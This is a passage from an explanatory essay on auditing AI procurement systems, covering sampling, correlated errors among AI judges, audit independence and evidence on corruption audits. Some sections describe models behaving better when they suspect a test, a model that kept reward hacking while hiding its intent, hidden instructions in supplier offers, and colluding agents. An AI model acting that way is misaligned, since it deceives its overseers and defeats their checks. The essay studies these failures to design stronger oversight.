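Nuclear inspectors also come on random dates and at short notice. At some fuel plants, operators must file their data almost as events happen, before they know whether an inspection is coming, so they can't adjust the records to suit a visit. The purchasing body could do the same by sending the auditor the hourly fingerprint of its log, after which the auditor draws random order numbers. Nobody can then alter an order because the auditor has picked it. (People who expect random checks may also behave better, but the formula gives no credit for that.)

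### How financial auditors plan theirs

Auditors of company accounts start from the risk of giving a wrong opinion. PCAOB's *AS 1101*, a standard from the board that oversees company auditors in the United States, describes three risks that lead to it. Inherent risk is how prone an account is to serious errors before anyone applies controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's own controls will not prevent or catch such an error in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures will miss it too. The standard gives no formula, but textbooks usually multiply the three:

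audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose the auditor of the purchasing system will accept a 5% audit risk and puts the inherent risk at 50% and the control risk at 40%. Detection risk can then be as high as 25%, since 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05. With β at 0.25 instead of 0.05, the auditor needs about 1,400 checks to find at least one of 100 bad orders, less than half the earlier number. If the auditor does not trust the body's controls, control risk is 100%, detection risk can be no higher than 10%, and the sample rises to about 2,300.

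Good controls make a public body's audits cheaper, which gives the body a reason to maintain them but also to exaggerate how good they are. PCAOB rules therefore say auditors must test controls before relying on them. The percentages are still matters of judgment, and nobody has enough experience with AI purchasing systems to know their inherent risk.

A deeper weakness is that the multiplication is valid only if the controls and the auditor fail independently, or if the auditor has estimated detection risk specifically for errors that get past the controls. If the body watches its orders with an AI monitor and the auditor uses a similar AI tool, the tool may also tend to miss the orders that get past the monitor.

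### The cost of delay

The damage a fault does before anyone corrects it is

harm = decisions per day × fault rate × loss per fault × days to detect and stop

The purchasing system makes about 3,333 decisions a day. If 1% are bad and the full $2,000 is lost on each, the body loses about $67,000 a day. Suppose the auditor samples 3,000 orders at the end of the month, takes three weeks to review them, and waits two more weeks while officials decide what to do. By then, a fault that began on the first of the month will have run for 65 days and cost about $4.3 million.

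The auditor could check the same 3,000 orders, 100 a day. If 1% of orders are bad, each day's checks have a 63% chance of including a bad one, so the auditor would usually find one within two days. If officials suspended the system two days later, the loss would be about $270,000.

If the body checks a random 3% of orders as they happen, the first bad order it catches will be, on average, the 33rd to occur, whatever the fault rate. It therefore loses about $67,000 before the first detection, whether the fault affects 1% of orders and takes a day to find or affects 0.1% and takes ten days. After detection, losses depend heavily on the fault rate. At 1%, another 467 bad orders, worth more than $930,000, go through if officials deliberate for two weeks. Doubling the number of checks would save about $33,000, while a standing rule that officials suspend the system within a day of a confirmed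 fault would save more than $850,000.

A single bad order may look like an isolated mistake. A reviewer who needs to see three bad orders before suspecting a pattern will wait, on average, until the system has made 100 of them. Evidence can also disappear before an auditor looks. The IAEA considers how long traces of an event last when it calculates the chance that inspectors will notice it. If a fake supplier's website stays up for ten days and an auditor checks suppliers on one random day a month, they have about a one in three chance of seeing it.

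### Where sampling fails

All of these calculations depend on a reviewer being able to tell a bad order from a good one. A duplicate payment is easy to identify, but competent buyers may disagree about which of two consultancy firms made the better bid. Suppose two reviewers separately rework the same 300 consultancy orders. One objects to 12, the other to 15, and only 4 orders are on both lists. The fault rate is 4% or 5% if only one reviewer's list is used, 1.3% if both must object, and 7.7% if an objection from either is enough. A larger sample will not settle which figure is right. The auditor could report the disagreement along with the rate, or check something reviewers do agree on, such as whether the system scored every bidder by the published rules.

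Sampling cannot rule out very rare, very large losses, even when everyone agrees on what went wrong. Suppose one order in ten million would be ruinous. To show with 95% confidence that such orders are no more common than that, an auditor would need to check about 30 million orders and find no ruinous ones. The purchasing system would take 25 years to produce that many, and its developer would have replaced the model many times by then. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, similarly concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods cannot feasibly establish that software on which lives depend is reliable enough. A body therefore has to prevent ruinous orders with a spending cap or human approval.

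Sampling can also fail when the bad orders are clustered. The formula holds however they are arranged, as long as the auditor is equally likely to pick any set of n orders. But auditors often save time by choosing one day or one department and checking everything in it. If all 100 bad orders fell on the same day, an auditor who checked all 3,333 orders from one random day would have a one in thirty chance of finding them. Drawing slightly fewer orders at random from the whole month would give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

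Someone who knows how the auditor chooses which orders to check can do more damage. If the auditor looks only at orders above $10,000, a dishonest supplier can keep its orders below that amount. Nuclear inspectors worry about "borrowing", in which a state moves material from one plant to another so that inspectors count it twice, and they sometimes inspect several plants at once to prevent it. Two departments could similarly show an auditor the same delivery of laptops on different days. The AI system may also treat an order more carefully if something in the file marks it for review, so the auditor should choose orders only after the system has decided on them.

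### Letting AI check everything

An AI auditor could read all 100,000 orders, so no bad order would be missed just because it was outside the sample. The auditor might still fail to recognize a bad order, or might flag a good one by mistake.

Suppose 100 orders are bad, and the AI auditor flags 90 of them along with 1% of the good ones. It then flags 1,089 orders, 999 of them wrongly. At half an hour each, people would need about 545 hours to examine them, the work of three or four full-time reviewers, and would find a real fault in about one in twelve. This is still far more efficient than random checking, in which nine reviewers would check 3,000 orders and find only about three of the bad ones.

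The estimate that the AI auditor recognizes 90% of bad orders is much less certain. The purchasing system has already judged all these orders acceptable, so the auditor is looking for cases that misled another AI system. If both run on the same model, text hidden in a supplier's offer may mislead both. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when a system and its checker fail from the same cause.

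### Separately written programs that failed together

Software engineers hoped to avoid such failures by having separate teams each write their own version of the same program. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, a computer runs several versions at once and takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a thousand runs and they fail independently, any two will fail together once in a million runs.

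In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simplified anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of a program they had tested heavily.

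Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But in 1,255 cases two or more failed together, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced, and in two cases eight failed at once. The test statistic for the difference was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would have rejected independence at the 99% level.

Some students had made the same mistakes without copying each other, and the joint failures included programs from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one overlooked that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The student with the most experience of this kind of software made several of the same mistakes as others. About half of the faults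 turned up in at least two programs.

Knight and Leveson were cautious about generalizing their result. They had tested one small problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. They concluded that engineers who assumed the versions would fail independently would overestimate their reliability, but not that multiple versions were useless. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the attacks misstated what they had done. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with multiple versions again because language models write programs so cheaply.

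### Nine AI judges with about two votes

AI models have more in common than those students did, since developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much this reduces the value of a panel. Nine models from seven families, including OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. One hundred people had already judged each pair, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

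A formula from survey statistics converts the overlap in errors into an effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Kohli found a correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent ones. Adding judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about 2.6.

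All nine AI models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. So an auditor's report that nine AI systems unanimously cleared an order is much weaker evidence than it sounds.

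Choosing models from different companies did little to make their errors less correlated. The correlation was almost as strong between model families (0.389) as within them (about 0.436), and the most similar pair came from Anthropic and Google. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Part of the overlap may come from the test, because many of the pairs were ambiguous and a model that disagreed with a bare majority of people was not clearly wrong. But on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent judges, and in a different test with fixed right answers they were worth 2.0. By the same method, panels of people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8. The exact figures may not apply to auditing purchases, because the study tested models that are no longer current, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had them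 classify sentences rather than audit.

### Three kinds of independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander use the same formula in a scheme for grading audits of AI agents. They argue that an auditor can be independent in one respect and not in another, and they grade independence in three respects, each from 0 to 3.

Principal independence depends on who controls the auditor. An agent that reviews itself gets a 0, a second team inside the same organisation gets a 1, and an auditor with enforceable access rights who is appointed by an outside party gets a 3. Substrate independence depends on which components the auditor and the audited system share, such as the model family, the safety filters and the software that connects the model to its tools. Evidence independence depends on who could have altered the records. A system's own account gets a 0, ordinary logs from its provider get a 1, and logs whose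 fingerprints are held by an outside party get a 2.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. A regulator's auditor gets a 0 for using the audited system's model to read that system's account of itself, because a failure in either the model or the records would ruin the audit. If a vendor will not disclose what its system consists of, Ghanem and Al-Bander allow a substrate grade of at most 1, on the principle that "unknown is not independent".

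They then calculate how often such audits would succeed, using a method that engineers apply to backup equipment. Let γ be the probability that shared components make every auditor miss a fault along with the system. When no shared cause strikes, each party misses the fault separately with probability q. With k auditors, the fault escapes everyone with probability

γ + (1 − γ)q^k

where q^k shrinks toward zero as k grows. More auditors of the same kind therefore cannot push the probability below γ. Suppose the system and each auditor miss 10% of faults and 90% of those misses have a shared cause, so that γ is 9%. A hundred such auditors would still let 9% of faults through, while a single auditor of equal skill who erred independently would let through 1%.

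It is still unknown whether this floor exists or how high it is. For Kohli's panel, the calculation gives a floor of 4.6%, assuming a miss rate of 10%. But a reader, Taiko Toeda, showed that the same correlation can arise without a shared cause if some faults are harder to spot than others. Nine reviewers would together miss 4.64% of faults under the shared-cause explanation and 0.94% under Toeda's. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept that 4.6% is only an upper bound on the floor, and that researchers would need panels of at least three reviewers to tell the two explanations apart.

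The paper's best-known figure is 5.9%, the share of a procurement agent's missed faults that a company's internal audit team finds and reports. The team checks the agent with a second agent from the same model family, using the provider's logs. If 90% of the second agent's misses have a shared cause, it catches only 9.9% of the faults that the first agent missed. If the team then reports 60% of those, the result is 0.6 × 9.9%, or 5.9%. This figure applies to duplicate invoices and to hidden instructions in a supplier's note. It is zero for faults that involve rewriting the logs and for secret cooperation between the two agents, because the records can't reveal them.

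Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed the 90% and 60% figures rather than measuring them. When they varied both over plausible ranges, the result ran from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation also leaves out anything the human team might find on its own. It is a worked example of how a well-staffed audit could fail, and gives no evidence about how often real audits do.

Comparing the kinds of auditor is more informative than any single percentage, though the comparison also rests on assumed values. The table below gives each kind of auditor's worst result across the four kinds of fault, because a dishonest person who could choose the fault would choose the one that produces that result.

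| Who audits | What the auditor uses | Missed faults it finds and reports, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Same model family, provider's logs | 0% |
| Outside firm | Same model family, tamper-evident logs | 8.9% |
| Internal team | Other vendors' models and fixed rules, tamper-evident logs | 51.6% |
| Outside firm | Other vendors' models and fixed rules, tamper-evident logs | 77.3% |
| Auditor appointed by a regulator | Other vendors' models and fixed rules, provider's logs | 0% |

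On these assumptions, an internal team with different tools does much better than an outside firm with the same tools. The size of the advantage depends on how well other vendors' models avoid the system's mistakes, and Kohli's results give reason to doubt the value assumed here. A more cautious value lowers the 51.6% to 30.6% and the 77.3% to 45.8%. The two zeros stay the same because no auditor can find a log change that leaves no trace.

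### Dividing the checks

The auditor can find many faults without an AI model. An ordinary program can compare all 100,000 orders with the supplier register, look for duplicate invoices, add up related orders and check that the cheapest qualifying offer won. It does not share a model with the purchasing system, and hidden text in an offer cannot manipulate it. But it finds only the faults its programmer thought to look for, and it can still go wrong if it uses the same incomplete records as the system or if its programmer misunderstood the purchasing rules in the same way as the officials who configured the system.

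An AI auditor is more useful for problems that fixed rules cannot express, such as a specification written to suit one supplier. It should come from a different vendor than the system it audits. The human auditor should test it with planted bad orders and record both how many it catches and how often it wrongly flags good orders, since an AI auditor that flagged every order would catch all the planted ones. Real bad orders may be harder to find than planted ones, as with flaws planted in models.

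People then need to check a random sample of the orders that both the program and the AI auditor have cleared. They may miss some of the same difficult cases, but they are less likely to share the models' weaknesses. If the two automated checks clear 98,000 orders and people find nothing wrong in 300 of them, up to about 1% of the cleared orders, or 980 a month, could still be bad. To lower that limit to about 100 a month, people would have to check nearly 3,000 orders, however many AI systems had read them first.

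## What audits changed in the conduct of officials

The sampling calculations above treat the fault rate as fixed, but people who expect an audit may commit fewer faults, which is the deterrent effect of auditing. Audits also have a corrective effect when someone repairs what the auditor found, and an informative effect when voters, prosecutors or other officials act on the findings. Economists have measured these effects on officials, mostly by choosing at random which ones to audit and comparing those officials with the rest.

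### Village roads in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 villages in Java that were each about to surface a dirt road with money, typically about $8,800, from a national programme. Government auditors normally visited about 4% of such projects. In 283 of the villages, chosen at random, officials learned before building began that auditors would certainly come and would read out their findings at a public meeting.

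Olken measured theft separately from the audits. Once the roads were finished, engineers dug ten holes in each one to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, while surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. The team also built four short roads to find out how much material is lost without any theft. Olken calculated the missing money as the difference between what a village reported spending and the estimated cost of its road.

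About 27.7% of the money was missing in villages with the usual audit risk, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. The size of the drop is uncertain, and one adjustment to the comparison shrinks it from 8.5 to 4.8 percentage points. On a broader measure that includes culverts and retaining walls, the drop is about nine points whichever adjustment Olken used.

The threat of an audit seems to have caused most of the change in officials' conduct. The engineers took their measurements before the final audits, and villages that auditors had already visited during construction did not do significantly better than villages still waiting for a visit.

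Even when villages were certain to be audited, almost a fifth of the money went missing, probably because officials could be audited without being punished. The auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly breaches of procedure, such as a badly kept ledger or an improper tender, and seldom proof of theft. The threat of an audit had the most effect on village heads who faced re-election within two years. In their villages, only about 6% of the money was missing.

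Some officials may have replaced theft with favouritism. The auditors checked the accounts and the road but not who got the jobs, and in audited villages the project head's relatives became 14 percentage points more likely to do paid work on the road. The average household had a 30% chance of getting such work. Olken found no similar increase for other well-connected villagers, who should also have been reliable workers. This is evidence against the idea that officials hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard.

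The audits cost $335 per village and reduced the missing money by $468. Olken suspected that auditing a quarter or half of the villages might achieve most of the benefit for much less.

Auditing may also weaken other kinds of scrutiny. Olken separately invited hundreds of villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and found only a small average effect that could have been due to chance. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the data and found that involving villagers substantially reduced missing money where there was no audit, but had no effect where there was one. They argue that people monitor less when they can rely on a credible official audit.

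### The same audit risk, with different results

Olken tested audits on one kind of project. *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2018) describes an experiment in Brazil, run with the federal audit agency, that raised the audit risk for everything local governments did with the federal money the agency could audit. In May 2009 the agency told 120 randomly chosen municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later, which gave each a 25% risk, compared with about 5% a year elsewhere. The researchers then compared the audit findings in those 30 municipalities with findings in up to 90 others.

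A higher risk of audit reduced the signs of corruption in purchasing. Purchases with such signs accounted for about 18% of the audited money under the normal audit risk, and the higher risk cut this by about 10 percentage points. The share of individual purchases with such signs fell by about 15 points, from 32%. The spending figures count the full value of each suspect contract, so they overstate how much money was stolen. But Zamboni and Litschig estimate that even if only a tenth of that value was lost, the policy saved $6 million for $1.2 million in extra audits.

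Health care showed no improvement. About half of households said that community health workers visited less than once a month, the required minimum, and this proportion was almost the same under both levels of audit risk. The sample was too small to exclude a change of up to 21 percentage points in either direction. The higher audit risk also made no clear difference to a cash benefit for poor families, but its recipients mostly followed the rules already.

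Zamboni and Litschig attribute the contrast to what happens to people who are caught. An official who rigs a tender can lose the job, pay a fine and go to prison, and must document every step of the purchase, giving prosecutors evidence. A health worker who skips visits risks losing the job at most, and can dispute what the households say.

### When cheating stops paying

This explanation follows the economist Gary Becker, who in 1968 analysed crime as a choice that depends on the likely gain and the likely punishment. Let g be the gain from cheating, F the penalty, and p the probability of being caught and punished. Someone who is caught loses the gain and also pays the penalty, so the average return from cheating is (1 − p)g − pF. Cheating does not pay when this is zero or less, which means

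p ≥ g / (g + F)

Suppose a human buyer could take $2,000 through a fake order and, if caught, would have to return the money and pay an $18,000 penalty. Cheating no longer pays once the chance of being caught and punished reaches 2,000/20,000, or 10%. If the buyer only has to return the money, that chance must be 100%. Even if auditors never missed anything and punishment always followed, the penalty would have to be 19 times the gain at Brazil's usual audit risk of 5%, and three times the gain at a risk of 25%.

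In practice p, the chance that a fake order is penalized, is much lower than the chance of an audit. If an auditor checks 3% of orders, recognizes half of the fake ones and secures a penalty in 80% of those cases, p is only 1.2%. Deterring a $2,000 theft would then take a penalty of about $165,000, which few courts would impose.

Repeated theft is easier to deter, as long as finding one fake order leads the auditor to the rest. A buyer who places 100 fake orders has about a 70% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.988¹⁰⁰). If the auditor then reopens all the buyer's past orders and recovers the full $200,000, a penalty of about $85,000 is enough to make the scheme unprofitable. Without that search, the buyer loses only the money from the fake orders the auditor happened to check.

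The formula assumes that people know p and care only about their average return. Real officials have to guess the risk from what they see happen to themselves and others.

### How long the effect lasts

Brazil has chosen municipalities for audit by public lottery since 2003. By early 2015 it had audited 1,949 of them, some more than once. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compared municipalities drawn in the same lottery, some of which had been audited before. Auditors found about 8% fewer acts of corruption in the previously audited municipalities than in those audited for the first time. They found no clear difference in mismanagement, such as badly completed documents or poorly stored food.

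An audit also raised the chance of later legal action (a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction) by about 20%, though such action remained rare. Using a statistical model of mayors' and voters' choices, Avis and colleagues attributed 72% of the fall in corruption to fear of legal consequences. They found much less evidence that mayors were worried about losing votes or that voters had replaced corrupt mayors with honest ones.

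News of audits also reduced corruption in neighbouring municipalities. In municipalities with a local AM radio station, each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5%, but the researchers found no such effect where there were no local media. They think mayors were learning how likely an audit was. Nobody could calculate the risk for a whole term, because the government held as many as seven audit lotteries in some years and one in others.

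Mayors in Puerto Rico could predict when they would be audited. In *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians*, Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe (2016) compared municipalities audited before an election with those audited afterwards. Corruption was about 67% lower where voters would see the results before voting. But those same municipalities were no less corrupt in later audits, even though their mayors had won re-election more often.

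An earlier version of the study, *The Dynamic Effects of Information on Political Corruption* (2011), suggests a reason. Voters see only the results of what a mayor does, so a mayor with a better reputation can risk taking more in the next term. The audits had helped voters choose mayors who behaved well when it mattered but were not always honest.

The two programmes differ in too many ways to prove that unpredictable timing made the Brazilian effect last longer. Brazil's auditors also worked with the police, and an 8% reduction is small compared with 67%. Still, both results are a reason not to audit a public body on the same date every year, because its officials would know when to be careful.

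### When more checking achieves little

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested whether more inspections would help a regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat that had too few to enforce its pollution rules. The experiment covered 960 industrial plants, according to J-PAL's summary of the paper. The researchers doubled the inspection rate for some of the plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Inspectors then cited these plants for violations more than twice as often as the others, but the plants complied only slightly more.

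The extra inspections went to the wrong plants. When inspectors chose which plants to visit, half of the plants got less than one visit a year, while those they expected to be dirtiest might get ten. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the regulator's targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have, even though the regulator had poor information about the plants. The estimate comes from a model fitted to the experiment, since nobody ran a separate trial of targeted inspections.

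Random and targeted checks have different purposes, so this does not contradict the case for random samples. Auditors need random samples to estimate how many of the orders that don't look suspicious are bad, and to catch suppliers who have learned what looks suspicious and avoid it. But an auditor who wants to stop losses should spend most of the time left after random checks on orders flagged by complaints or alarms. The number of faults cited is a poor measure of success for either purpose, as the Indian regulator's doubled citations show.

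In Chile, audits made public purchasing less competitive. In *Distortion by Audit*, Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2024) compared cases just on either side of a cutoff and found that audits led public bodies to hold fewer auctions. Small firms, local firms and firms that already had the contract became more likely to win. The Cato Institute's *Can Audits Backfire?* explains that officials moved from auctions to direct contracts, contrary to the aim of the rules that the audits were supposed to enforce.

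The officials had a good reason to avoid auctions. An auction involves more steps than a direct contract, and Gerardino and colleagues found that auditors made more than twice as many checks on auctions as on comparable direct contracts and detected twice as many infractions. If an honest official has a 2% chance of committing an infraction on each step checked, the chance of at least one infraction is 15% for a direct contract with 8 checks and 33% for an auction with 20. An official who expects severe consequences can halve the risk by avoiding auctions.

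The Brazilian audits had the opposite effect. Auditors there treated an unduly restricted procedure as a violation in itself, and municipalities at higher risk of audit made fewer purchases by methods that limit competition. Most of the fall in corruption also came from such purchases. Officials in both countries seem to have responded to what the auditors counted. An auditor of an AI purchasing system could cause the same problem as in Chile by counting errors per order, because officials could lower the error rate by giving the system only the simplest purchases or by configuring it to ask for fewer offers. A comparison of prices paid for the same goods would be harder to manipulate in these ways.

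### Approval beforehand and audit afterwards

Some checks cost more than the faults they prevent. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 600 procurement officers in 26 districts of Punjab, Pakistan. The experiment shifted authority from the monitors who approved purchases to the officers who made them. Autonomy alone reduced the prices officers paid by 9%, without lowering quality.

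The gain was larger where the monitor tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year. Bandiera and colleagues also offered some officers bonuses for good performance and found that these had little effect unless the monitor approved purchases promptly. An officer can't earn a bonus for a bargain if someone else delays the purchase. The monitor is an agent too, so somebody has to check the monitor's conduct as well.

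The experiment reduced the monitors' power over purchases before they happened, so its result is not evidence against auditing. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, the researchers' own summary, recommends combining greater autonomy with a rigorous audit afterwards. The 9% also does not apply directly to software. A slow approver does not discourage an AI system, but the prices it is quoted can still expire while an order waits. If approval of the example system's $2,000 orders took a week and raised the average price by 2%, it would cost the public body $4 million a month and would have to prevent at least that much loss to be worthwhile.

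### Deterring the deployer

A company that runs an AI system can weigh penalties against gains, such as the money it saves by neglecting its duties, much as a dishonest official can. Suppose a contractor runs the purchasing system and saves $500,000 a year by not investigating alarms. If an audit has a 10% chance of exposing this and leading to punishment, the contractor must face a penalty of at least $4.5 million, on top of repaying the savings, to remove the financial incentive. If the law caps the penalty at $1 million, the chance must be at least one in three.

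Fines work less well on a public body because they move public money from one account to another, and the people who use the body's services are likely to lose out. Brazilian mayors, by contrast, could personally lose their office or go to prison. The officials who grant an AI system its authority, and the managers who run it for a contractor, could also be held personally responsible, but only for things they control.

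In Brazil, earlier audits reduced corruption, which officials choose, but did not clearly reduce mismanagement, which often comes from carelessness or lack of skill. Many of an AI system's faults will be like mismanagement, because nobody chose them. These results suggest that penalties should apply to people's decisions about the system, such as switching off a log, ignoring an alarm or renewing the system's authority without testing it, because penalties are more likely to change those decisions than to prevent faults nobody chose.

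Penalizing the deployer for every bad order could even make things worse, because the deployer is usually in a position to find a fault first and would have a reason not to look. Penalizing a failure to search for faults, and reducing the penalty for faults the deployer reports promptly, would give it a reason to look.

### Deterring the AI system

The AI system has no salary, career or liberty to lose, so nothing obviously corresponds to F in the formula. Developers can retrain the system and officials can replace it, but these measures work by changing the system directly. They do not depend on the system foreseeing a punishment and avoiding it, as a human buyer would.

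Audits can still have an effect similar to deterrence. Models sometimes recognize that they may be under test, and Hobbhahn's evidence suggests that they then do less covert harm. A purchasing system might also choose more carefully if its instructions mentioned an audit. The auditor can test this by running the same saved orders many times, with and without a sentence saying that an auditor may review the decision. If the sentence cuts the fault rate from 3% to 1%, officials could easily add it to every order.

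They should also treat such a result as bad news, because it would mean that the system can do better than it usually does and that its conduct depends on whether it expects anyone to check. The benefit might disappear with the next version of the model, or if the system learned to recognize which orders the auditor checks. The Puerto Rican mayors also behaved best when they knew the audit results would count.

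### What penalties can teach a model

Training is the closest thing to punishment for a model, since it makes conduct that scores badly less likely. But training can penalize only detected faults. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer committing the fault or by committing it in a way that escapes detection, and the training signal does not distinguish between the two.

In 2025, a team at OpenAI penalized a model during training when its written reasoning revealed that it intended to cheat on programming tasks. The model often kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention. Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately produced concealment by training their flawed models not to admit their flaws. This shows that training can cause concealment, but not how often it arises by accident.

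An auditor can be misled even if the model learns no new way to hide anything. Suppose 1,000 orders a month are faulty and the auditor's methods can detect 600 of them. The developer retrains the model on the detected faults, which removes 90% of the detectable faults and none of the others. The auditor's count falls by 90%, from 600 to 60, but the real number of faulty orders falls by only 54%, to 460, and the auditor cannot detect 400 of those.

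To guard against this, the auditor could keep a second method of checking and never let anyone use its findings to train the model. The body could still recover the money from any bad orders this method revealed. If both methods find fewer faults after retraining, the system has probably improved. If only the first method finds fewer, the model may have learned to pass that check. The developer would, however, have to do without some examples that might have helped it correct the model.

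Officials can also correct many faults without training the model. If the system pays invoices twice, they can make the payment software refuse duplicates. The model then gets no reward for hiding a duplicate, and the correction works whatever the model does.

### Correction and information

Correction can be more effective for software than for people. Dismissing one dishonest buyer out of fifty leaves the other forty-nine unchanged, but correcting how the purchasing system compares offers affects every later order. A mistaken correction also affects every later order, which is one more reason to repeat the earlier tests. A public body that rents its model can change the system's instructions and permissions itself, but depends on the developer to change the model.

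An audit of an AI system can also reveal more about systems that were not audited. Brazilian mayors learned from a neighbour's audit how likely they were to be audited themselves, but little about faults in their own administrations. If forty cities use the same model for purchasing and an auditor finds that hidden text in an offer can mislead the model in one city, the other thirty-nine have good reason to suspect the same fault. They still need to test for it, since their instructions and filters may differ. They can do so only if the first city shares the finding, but a dishonest supplier could use the same details to attack cities that have not yet fixed the problem. The auditor should therefore send the details to the developer and the other cities first, and publish them after a short fixed delay.

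## Complaints and courts: review that starts with the people affected

In all the checks described so far, an overseer looks for faults. People harmed by a decision can also report them, and they often know things an auditor would not find in a file, such as that a letter they supposedly ignored never arrived.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) introduced the terms "police-patrol" and "fire-alarm" oversight. In police-patrol oversight, legislators examine some of an agency's work on their own initiative, for example by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes). In fire-alarm oversight, legislators set up rules that let citizens and interest groups inspect an agency's decisions, object to them and seek a remedy.

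McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress rarely patrolled agencies for problems because it had sensibly chosen to wait for alarms, meaning complaints from the people affected. Many scholars had concluded from the scarcity of patrols that Congress neglected oversight. Legislators on patrol spend much of their time on decisions that hurt none of their supporters, and they still see only a small part of what an agency does. If they wait for alarms, they deal with real grievances, get credit from the voters they help, and leave most of the searching to other people.

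This explains why legislators prefer alarms, but it doesn't show that the public is better off, since somebody still has to look for problems. A trade association can employ lawyers to read every new rule, while a parent with two jobs may not have time to fill in a complaint form.

Overseers must also decide which alarms to believe. In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) returned to the 1984 distinction to ask what legislators can learn from oversight. A complaint is more credible if making it takes money or effort, or if lying brings a penalty. But a fee that discourages false complaints also discourages poor people from making true ones.

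Patrols take less effort than they did in 1984 because an AI auditor can read every decision, but they still depend on access. In November 2026 President Trump ordered federal contractors to consult his administration before responding to requests from Congress, which could make it harder for legislators to inspect software that a contractor runs.

### Where a complaint goes

Someone who objects to an official decision usually asks the agency to reconsider and then appeals to a tribunal, which can often replace the decision with its own. An ombudsman, an office Sweden created in 1809, investigates complaints free of charge and can obtain files that the complainant would never see. Many ombudsmen can also investigate without a complaint, but most can only recommend a remedy. A court conducting judicial review can annul a decision if officials acted unlawfully or gave inadequate reasons, but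 it leaves the merits to the officials.

For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, American federal courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), after herring fishermen challenged a rule that made them pay for the government observers on their boats. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though Congress can still leave a choice to an agency's discretion.

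The change matters for software because a program that applies a statute contains an interpretation of it. If a statute refers to income earned in each fortnight and a programmer divides the year's income by 26, a federal judge no longer has to accept that reading just because it is reasonable. But judges review such a reading only if someone sues, and they still largely defer to agencies on facts.

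### Flint

A complaint achieves little if nobody with the power to act responds to it. Michigan law lets the state give an emergency manager the powers of the mayor and council in a city in financial trouble. Such managers ran Flint, a city of about 100,000 people, from late 2011 to April 2015. In April 2014, the city stopped buying Detroit's water to save money and began drawing from the Flint River. Nobody treated the water to stop it from corroding the pipes, and lead got into the supply.

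Residents soon complained about rashes and about the water's colour and smell. In October 2014 General Motors stopped using the water at an engine plant because it corroded parts. The following March, the city council voted 7–1 to go back to Detroit's water. The emergency manager, Gerald Ambrose, called the vote "incomprehensible", and the council could not overrule him. State regulators kept insisting the water was safe.

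Residents and scientists had to prove the harm themselves. LeeAnne Walters, whose tap water was high in lead, worked with a federal regulator and with Virginia Tech researchers who tested about 250 homes. In September 2015 Mona Hanna-Attisha, a paediatrician, showed that more children had high levels of lead in their blood. The city switched back the next month, a year and a half after the first complaints.

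Flint's voters could not remove the manager, who answered to the state. A supplier would have a similar problem if complaints about the purchasing system went to the system's own mailbox, or to a clerk who could not suspend orders. The public body should send complaints to an official who can suspend orders, with copies to the auditor.

### Robodebt

In Australia, a welfare debt scheme continued even though most of the complaints that reached people with the power to decide them succeeded. From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services used software to demand repayment of benefits from people it believed had under-reported their earnings. The software took each person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earn nothing and correctly claim benefits for the other half. The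 software would calculate that they had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which they had reported no income.

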